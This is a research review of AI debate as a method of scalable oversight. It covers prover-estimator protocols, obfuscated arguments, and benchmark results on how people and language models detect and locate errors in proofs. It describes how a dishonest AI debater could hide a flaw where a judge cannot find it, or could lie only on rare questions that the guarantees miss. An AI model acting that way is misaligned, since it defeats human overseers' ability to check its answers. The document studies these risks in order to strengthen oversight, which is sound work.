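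A prover might also ignore what it knows and choose intervals at random, but then its average reward is 0, the same as if it knew nothing. The estimator therefore needs to extract only the knowledge that affects the prover's moves, which it can do by querying the prover's strategy.

This depends on the estimator having access to that strategy. A commenter on the 2025 post asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both sides have the same heuristics, as two copies of one model would. He thought the prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar estimator that can see its context or internal reasoning. The assumption fails if the prover is a stronger or very different model, and Irving expected such a prover to find arguments the estimator couldn't defend against.

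### Correct arguments that fail

Stability matters only for completeness. The soundness proof doesn't assume it, so the estimator can limit a dishonest prover's reward however fragile the prover's argument is. But an honest prover with a fragile argument can also receive very little reward.

Suppose a correct claim is split over three levels, with each claim divided into ten subclaims that must all be true, and the protocol's limit is ρ = 4. The estimator wrongly gives the claim a probability of 0 and spreads the supposed error evenly, so it gives each subclaim 90% after the first split, 99% after the second and 99.9% after the third. The prover knows that every leaf is true, but it can gain at most 0.001, by saying that 99.9% is too low. With a stable argument it would have gained at least 1/256, or about 0.004. The estimator would give the same probabilities to an obfuscated argument of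 the same shape for a false claim.

Raising the limit to ρ = q would admit every argument, since no step with q subclaims can be more sensitive than that. In the example, this would lower the guaranteed reward to 1/10,000, and keeping η in proportion would make the estimator's bound about 1,500 times larger. For a million-line proof split in half 20 times, the guaranteed reward would be about 1/2,000,000. The protocol would still reward honesty, but the reward would be too small to train on.

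Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the restriction reasonable for questions that rest on human judgement. Scientists who combine many studies in a meta-analysis often repeat it with each study left out in turn, and they distrust a result that depends on a single study. The prover also needs only one stable argument for its answer. If it has several unstable arguments and a stable one, training should push it towards the stable one, because the unstable ones receive less reward.

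### The error in the first version

Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper as authors, traced the error to the use of conditional probabilities in the definition of stability. Limiting the error in each conditional probability keeps errors from bunching together. The corrected definition limits only the overall error in each subclaim, which allows estimates in which the 66 papers are usually all correct but occasionally wrong in large groups. With a 5% limit, the chance of a wrong conclusion can then be 19%, instead of less than one in a million.

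The correction therefore makes stability harder to achieve. The first theorem required errors to halve between the subclaims and the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote in their post that if the estimator believes each subclaim with 90% probability, it should believe the main claim with, say, 95%. They proved that enough independent evidence makes this possible, using John von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 at any step whose answers could change the conclusion, so errors can't shrink there. Even a unanimous vote of 99 papers has a ρ of about 2, so an estimator that gives each paper a 90% chance can give the conclusion about 80%.

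Majority votes still help, since a ρ of 2 is far better than a ρ of 99. But someone has to establish that most of the evidence supports the conclusion, and this may depend on whether the pieces of evidence are independent. A judge can't determine independence by checking the pieces one at a time. Brown-Cohen and Irving list as an open question whether a person could tell if three pieces of evidence are independent.

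### Average questions and a prover that moves first

The guarantee covers averages over many questions, so the judge can't use it to determine whether the prover was right on any particular one. With δ = 1%, an estimator could be completely wrong on nearly one question in 200 and still pass every test. A prover that lied only on such questions would lose almost nothing. The theorem doesn't limit which questions these are, so they might be the ones where a wrong answer does the most harm.

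The order of play also matters because the proof builds the estimator from a fixed prover, so a change in the prover's strategy requires a new estimator. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then responds. A Stackelberg equilibrium is a strategy that serves the leader best when the follower always responds well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the prover is nearly always right in any such equilibrium. Suppose solvability and stability each fail on at most a fraction ε of the questions. A prover that is wrong on a fraction w of the questions earns at most about (1 − w)/ρᵈ⁺¹, while an honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹. If the prover can't gain much by changing its strategy, w can't be much above 2ε. Allowing for η and for a slightly imperfect equilibrium raises the limit to 5ε. If each condition fails on 1%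 of questions, for example, the prover is wrong on fewer than 5%.

In training, this suggests updating the estimator several times for every update to the prover, so that the prover always faces an opponent adapted to its current strategy. Li and colleagues regard the Stackelberg condition as much weaker than what their own sampling protocol provides. In that protocol, honest play is each side's best strategy on every individual question, whatever the other side does, so they expect training to be more stable and tractable. Their second debater can also calculate its strategy directly, so it doesn't have to learn it in training.

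Both protocols treat the judge's answers as correct. A commenter on the 2025 post imagined a judge who always rates claims with a negative tone as improbable. The estimator could try to predict the biased answers, but these might contradict one another, and the prover could then choose subclaims that forced the estimator to either contradict itself or disagree with the judge. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. He thought one should ask separately whether the full argument would be safe with the judge's errors in it, and whether training on debates would lead to something like that argument.

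### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with the protocol. Their questions came from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Copies of the same one-billion-parameter model played the prover and the estimator, and larger commercial models stood in for the judge at the leaves. They trained for up to 100 rounds, updating the estimator every round and the prover every fifth round.

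Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. The estimator rated all of them near 50%, although it had access to the passage.

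Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural, because rewards that favour honesty in equilibrium don't necessarily lead gradient-based training to that equilibrium. Their experiment can't establish this, since they also list the small models, shallow trees and noisy judge among the likely causes, and a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts would fail under any form of recursive debate. They also trained the estimator directly on the leaf judge's labels instead of on the protocol's rewards. None of the debates contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment didn't test the protocol's main purpose.

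### Barnes's objection

In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading because it implies that the work avoids obfuscation.

Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked Barnes whether this was because she had already known that obfuscated arguments threaten only completeness, or because she thought the existence of a small estimator was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes answered that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked for a way to tell a certain class of honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same, and she didn't think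 the new protocol solved the examples in their post.

One of those examples was the two-step proof that a primality test is reliable. Both steps have to be true, so if the debaters keep splitting each step in the same way, the argument becomes as sensitive as an argument can be, and the protocol gives an honest prover almost no reward for it. Yet a debater who knows the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma is right. The factoring argument is equally sensitive, but there the debaters have no such ability. Barnes hoped for a protocol that could distinguish cases where the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw from cases where they wouldn't. Such a protocol would let a judge trust some long, sensitive arguments that prover-estimator debate has to reject.

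Barnes also hoped that the problem might be rare. It may be difficult to build obfuscated arguments for arbitrary claims, and she thought it plausible that her own method didn't work under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. There may also usually be a short, stable argument for anything the debaters know. Barnes thought exceptions were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing any translations, but they might be uncommon. The honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might simply have used the wrong tactics, when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

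Irving agreed with her comment. According to the post, the paper offers one route to stability but doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. When another reader asked for a claim that might lack a stable argument, Barnes pointed to any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. She added that an argument has to be compact as well as stable, because what matters is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is dishonest.

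Irving added that the prover must be able to answer its own subclaims. Otherwise, a prover could encode any argument as a polynomial, which spreads each error over many points and so produces plenty of independent evidence. The argument would then be stable, but the prover could not know the values it was supposed to defend.

Pfau suggested a way to test how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters would see a textbook proof and argue, before a judge who can't see it, about whether it uses a particular theorem. The dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't settle the question. The honest debater would have to explain why one proof is the more natural choice for a textbook, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like. Irving thought most debate experiments since 2020 had been too small to detect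 obfuscation. Barnes wanted future experiments to use well-trained judges and to test whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin.

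## Measurements of error detection and error location in people and models

Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often hide an error where nobody will find it. Their evidence came from debates about physics problems among a small group of people. Several teams have since measured how often people and language models reject a flawed solution, and how often they can also identify its first error. The second rate is nearly always lower, often by 20 percentage points or more.

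### Physics debates between people

The debaters knew more physics than the judges, which represented the gap between a capable AI system and its human supervisor. Four people took part in many of the debates and helped think through the problems, as did paid contractors. Barnes and Christiano hired the judges online. Many early judgements were poor, partly because the judges weren't paying attention, so the researchers introduced a short test. To pass, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. The physics requirement excluded people who might have solved the debate problems unaided.

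Another person, who knew about as much physics as a judge, answered the debaters' questions about what a problem meant without seeing the debate. Debaters were sometimes unsure which assumptions a problem allowed, so the researchers added this role to keep the debates from turning into arguments about wording.

Each node of an argument tree held a question with an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers at the nodes directly below had to imply the dishonest answer at that node. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw in these trees without examining every node.

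This is thin evidence for a general claim. Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for the work. People played the part of the models, and the researchers changed the rules when someone found a way to exploit them. She and Christiano published examples but no figure for how often an honest debater failed to find a flaw. A systematic test with other experts was still missing, and Barnes said she would be excited to see someone run one. But she noted that people may not be naturally good at building obfuscated arguments, so even if experts found every flaw in the human ones, a model might still build better ones.

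It is therefore unclear whether the flaws in the 2020 trees were too hard to find, since a physicist given an afternoon might have found them.

### Rejecting a proof and finding its first error

Most of the later measurements come from research on grading the work of language models. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an early result from Saunders and colleagues (2022), in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they read critiques written by a model. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits Tyen and colleagues with introducing the task of locating the first mistake as a separate test. Their main result is the title of their paper, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location*.

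That is no longer true of the best models, although their success depends heavily on which model made the error. ProcessBench, a 2024 test, measures how well a model finds the first error in solutions that mostly come from weak or middling models. A specialized 72-billion-parameter model scored 78 out of 100 on it, but only 37 on *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a harder test built from the solutions of three leading models. Llama 3.3 70B, a general-purpose model, fell from 58 to 2.5.

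Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 solve 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof. Fifty-two annotators marked every step of 200 solutions. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average, and reviewing it took another 63. The annotators found 42 solutions entirely correct and at least one error in each of the other 158.

Pandit and colleagues then asked 29 models to mark the same solutions. The table shows how six of the models did on the 158 flawed solutions when they had to label every step as right or wrong. A model rejects a solution if it labels any step as wrong. It finds the first error if the first step it labels as wrong is also the first step the annotators labeled as wrong. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

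| Model | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First error found | Share of rejections with the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| o3 | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 6 | 23% |

GPT-5 rejected 94% of the flawed solutions but found the first error in only 68%. Part of this gap comes from the marking rules. The annotators also counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier error, so the average flawed solution contains about five wrong steps, and a model that misses the first may still reject the solution because it detects a later one.

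Asking models directly for the first error, rather than having them label every step, didn't reliably help. GPT-5 found 99 first errors when asked directly, compared with 107 when it labelled every step. Gemini 2.5 Pro found about as many either way, but when asked directly it also named an error in 20 of the 42 correct solutions, compared with eight when it labelled every step.

The weaker models mostly failed by approving nearly everything. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed that an equation held in general after proving it at a single point. The annotators caught this, but a 36-billion-parameter model marked the step as correct. Errors by stronger models were also harder to catch. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each caught the smallest share of wrong steps in solutions that Gemini wrote. Gemini's difficulty in catching its own errors is a concern for debate, because the critic is usually a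 copy of the model that made the argument.

Newer models do better on easier material. Wang and colleagues collected 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory, all written by GPT-4o, a much older model. Experts labelled each proof as correct or marked its first wrong step. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 88% of the proofs and the exact label on 72%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89% and 72%, and DeepSeek-v4-Pro 71% and 48%. GPT-5.4 therefore correctly judged 56 proofs to be flawed but chose the wrong step. The gap would be larger as a percentage of the flawed proofs alone, since a correct proof has no error to locate.

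### Saying what the error is

A model can also pick the right step for a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues asked models and human experts to reject flawed work and describe the error. Another model then judged whether each description matched an expert's. The figures in the table cover only flawed items.

| Who judged | Material | Rejected | Error correctly described |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 160 wrong answers to medical questions | 78% | 66% |
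| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | the same | 79% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | the same | 24% | 5% |
| o3-mini | 191 flawed science solutions | 96% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | the same | 92% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 95 flawed solutions using theorems | 99% | 75% |
| A clinician | wrong answers to medical questions | 44% | 34% |
| Programmers | 633 wrong arguments about code | 92% | 60% |
| A lawyer | 196 flawed sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
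| A Lojban expert | 98 flawed sentences about Lojban grammar | 87% | 87% |

These models date from early 2025 or before and are weak by current standards, but the human results still hold. The programmers nearly always knew when an argument about a piece of code reached the wrong verdict, but their explanation of the error matched the reference only 60% of the time. Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar rules, is the only case in the table with no gap between detecting an error and locating it, probably because precise rules leave experts less room to describe the same fault differently.

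The high rejection rates for science partly reflect a tendency to reject correct solutions too. o3-mini rejected 96% of the flawed solutions, but it accepted only 55% of the correct ones. Some descriptions of errors may also have been reasonable without matching the reference. Recchia and colleagues estimated a ceiling by giving a model both the correct and the flawed version of each solution and asking for the first error. Its description matched the reference 93% of the time for the solutions using theorems, but only 74% for the science solutions. So some of the apparent failures to find errors in the science solutions are probably disagreements about how to describe them.

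People and models were much worse at identifying the fault in a bad argument when it reached the right verdict. Recchia and colleagues selected 314 arguments that correctly said whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. The programmers' descriptions of the fault matched the reference in 26% of cases and o3-mini's in 24%. Both had scored about 60% on arguments with a wrong verdict. A wrong verdict apparently helps people and models find where the reasoning fails.

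### Telling the checker the right answer

The honest debater in an obfuscated argument starts out certain that the conclusion is false. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, came close to testing how much this certainty helps. They collected 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*. Three leading models wrote the solutions in numbered steps, and nobody inserted any errors. Eighty-three solutions reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer despite an error along the way.

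Eight models, from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, looked for the first false step in each solution, once without the correct answer and once with it. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. Without the answer, the models flagged 62% of the 107 flawed solutions on average and found the exact step in 26%. With it, they flagged 84% and found the step in 38%. Knowing the answer therefore improved detection by 22 points but location by only 12.

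Many of the extra flags came too late in the solution, and the share placed after the true first error rose from 21% to 35%. Yeadon and colleagues think this is consistent with models working backwards from the wrong answer, although the experiment can't confirm it. They also point out that a simple program could score well on verdicts without locating any errors. By comparing each final answer with the correct one, it would catch all 83 solutions with wrong answers and raise no false alarms.

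False answers had an equally clear effect. In a second experiment, seven of the models read solutions with wrong conclusions, along with a note saying the conclusions were correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. In 55% of the cases where a model had found the exact error without being given an answer, the false note led it to pass the solution.

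The researchers then paired 50 sound solutions with a wrong answer labelled as correct. The rate of flagging rose by 58 points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the model blamed a particular step instead of the conclusion, although the reasoning contained no false step according to the reference labels. A critic who is convinced that a conclusion is wrong may therefore blame a step in a sound argument, so a judge in a debate should check the step before giving the critic credit.

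### How often people agree on the step

All these scores depend on human labels, and people often disagree about where an argument first goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators marked 18 solutions independently. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error. They agreed only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps count as a match.

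The annotators disagreed most about exploratory reasoning, where a solver tries an approach, finds that it doesn't work and drops it. The final rules count a false claim made while exploring as an error, but don't penalize a correct calculation that leads nowhere. In the main study, when physicists and a debate between two models both identified a step as wrong, they chose the same step about half the time, compared with about 15% if steps were chosen at random.

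Unclear labels lower the location scores, but the gap remains when the label is clear. On 19 solutions, the physicists, the debating models and the final reference all chose the same first error. The eight models found that step 38% of the time without the correct answer and 63% with it, both well above the averages for all the flawed solutions.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) defines the target error differently. Its annotators separate fatal errors, which invalidate the proof, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. They record the first fatal error and ignore later ones. The distinction would matter for the 24 physics solutions with right answers, because only two of their errors undermined the argument for the answer. Of the rest, eight were in abandoned or repaired lines of reasoning, seven were in side remarks, and seven were slips that didn't affect the result.

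*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses 16 proofs of research-level problems. Expert referees identified 24 errors in 13 of them. A checker must locate an error and give the right reason for it. This excludes lucky guesses, but 16 proofs are too few to measure small differences between checkers.

### When a computer checks each step

Formal proof avoids disputes about which step is wrong. A proof in Lean must spell out every step in an unambiguous language, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, accepts only steps that follow from the rules. If a step fails, the software marks the place. An author who can't yet prove a step can insert the placeholder "sorry", so a search for that word lists every gap. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a complete proof that took the AI model Claude about eleven days in August 2026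 and contains no such placeholders.

Translating an existing proof into Lean can expose errors that readers have missed. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, has a published proof of about 15,000 pages. Until a computer checked it, people had to find its errors by reading. Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, thank 18 readers for finding errors in a series of books that sets out the proof. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that its AI agents had produced a computer-checked version of the proof in 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

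Lean can find a bad step mechanically only after someone has translated the argument into its formal language. When a prover fails to prove a translated step, the published claim may be false, the translation may be wrong, or the prover may be too weak. *ProofGap* (2026) suggests how common the last problem is. It breaks textbook solutions to 3,015 exercises in mathematical analysis into 26,116 small formal claims. On exercises where the AI provers couldn't prove the full theorem, they proved only 26% to 29% of these claims on average. The solutions came from a textbook, so most of the unproved claims were presumably true.

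Wang and colleagues designed FaithSieve to deal with these problems in ordinary written proofs. It works in three stages:

1. A language model splits the proof into small changes of state, each with its assumptions and its current goal. It scores how suspicious each change looks and selects the earliest suspicious ones, along with a few that come before them.
2. The system turns each selected change into an explicit claim and translates it into Lean. Simple numerical claims go to an arithmetic checker instead. A separate check compares the translation with the original. If they match, the system tries to prove the claim or, if it looks wrong, its negation. A failed or unfinished attempt counts as inconclusive.
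3. The system reports the earliest step with reliable evidence against it. If it has none, a language model weighs the remaining evidence.

With GPT-5.4 as the underlying model, FaithSieve raised the share of exact labels on the 350 olympiad proofs from 72% to 81%, and the share of correct verdicts from 88% to 94%. The gap between the two shares narrowed from 16 points to 12 on these proofs, and from 12 to 8 on 200 university-level proofs.

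The system depends on small steps and accurate translations. Suppose a proof derives b from a and then c from b, and the first inference is invalid. If the system checks both inferences as one step, a strong prover may find its own route from a to c and miss the bad inference. An inaccurate translation can also hide an error, because the computer-checked proof is then of a slightly different claim. When Wang and colleagues had the system judge the original, larger steps, exact labels fell to 61%. When they relaxed the check on translations, the figure was 71%, slightly worse than GPT-5.4's result without Lean.

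### Overlooked errors and intractable ones

The physics solutions and olympiad proofs contain errors that a reader can miss but could find with enough care. The argument that RSA-2048 is prime contains an error that nobody knows how to find with a feasible amount of work. In either case, an honest debater could say "this is wrong, but I can't say where".

Solutions in the *Hard2Verify* test average about nine steps. A model can read all of them, so when it fails to find the first error, it has usually read the false step and judged it true. In the factoring argument, by contrast, the debater would recognize a false leaf immediately but doesn't know where to look.

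Tests with human labels almost always measure the first kind of failure, because people can label only the errors they find. The longest solution in *Hard2Verify* took an annotator four hours. For the science questions in *FindTheFlaws*, experts reviewed and often rewrote flawed drafts to make the errors subtle, but made sure each solution had a clear first error. If no expert could find the error in a solution, the solution would have been labelled correct.

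Extra effort also affects the two kinds of error differently. When Pandit and colleagues let gpt-oss-120B reason for longer before marking each step, its score for labelling steps rose from 61 to 75. With a smaller model, taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference. They suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so a few careful readings help more than many quick ones. Moderate extra work doesn't help find the factors of RSA-2048.

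Low scores on these tests therefore aren't evidence that obfuscated arguments are common, and a perfect score wouldn't show that debate can handle them. But the scores do matter for debates whose rules require the honest side to identify a false subclaim at every level, because a debater who chooses wrongly can lose even when no flaw is hidden. Suppose a debater chose correctly 68% of the time, the rate at which GPT-5 found first errors in flawed olympiad solutions. If its choices at ten levels were independent and equally difficult, it would reach a false leaf about 2% of the time. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since real subclaims should get easier further down the tree.

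It isn't always obvious in advance whether an error is obfuscated or has only been overlooked. An error in a 15,000-page proof can go unnoticed for years because few people read that page, and AI agents may then find it within weeks. The flaws in the 2020 physics trees might also have only been overlooked, since the trees were small enough for someone to check every node. To find out, researchers could give the trees to physicists and current models, allow them increasing amounts of time, and record how many flaws they find. If the number kept rising, the flaws had only been overlooked. If it stayed near zero, that would be better evidence of obfuscation, though someone with a better idea might still find them.
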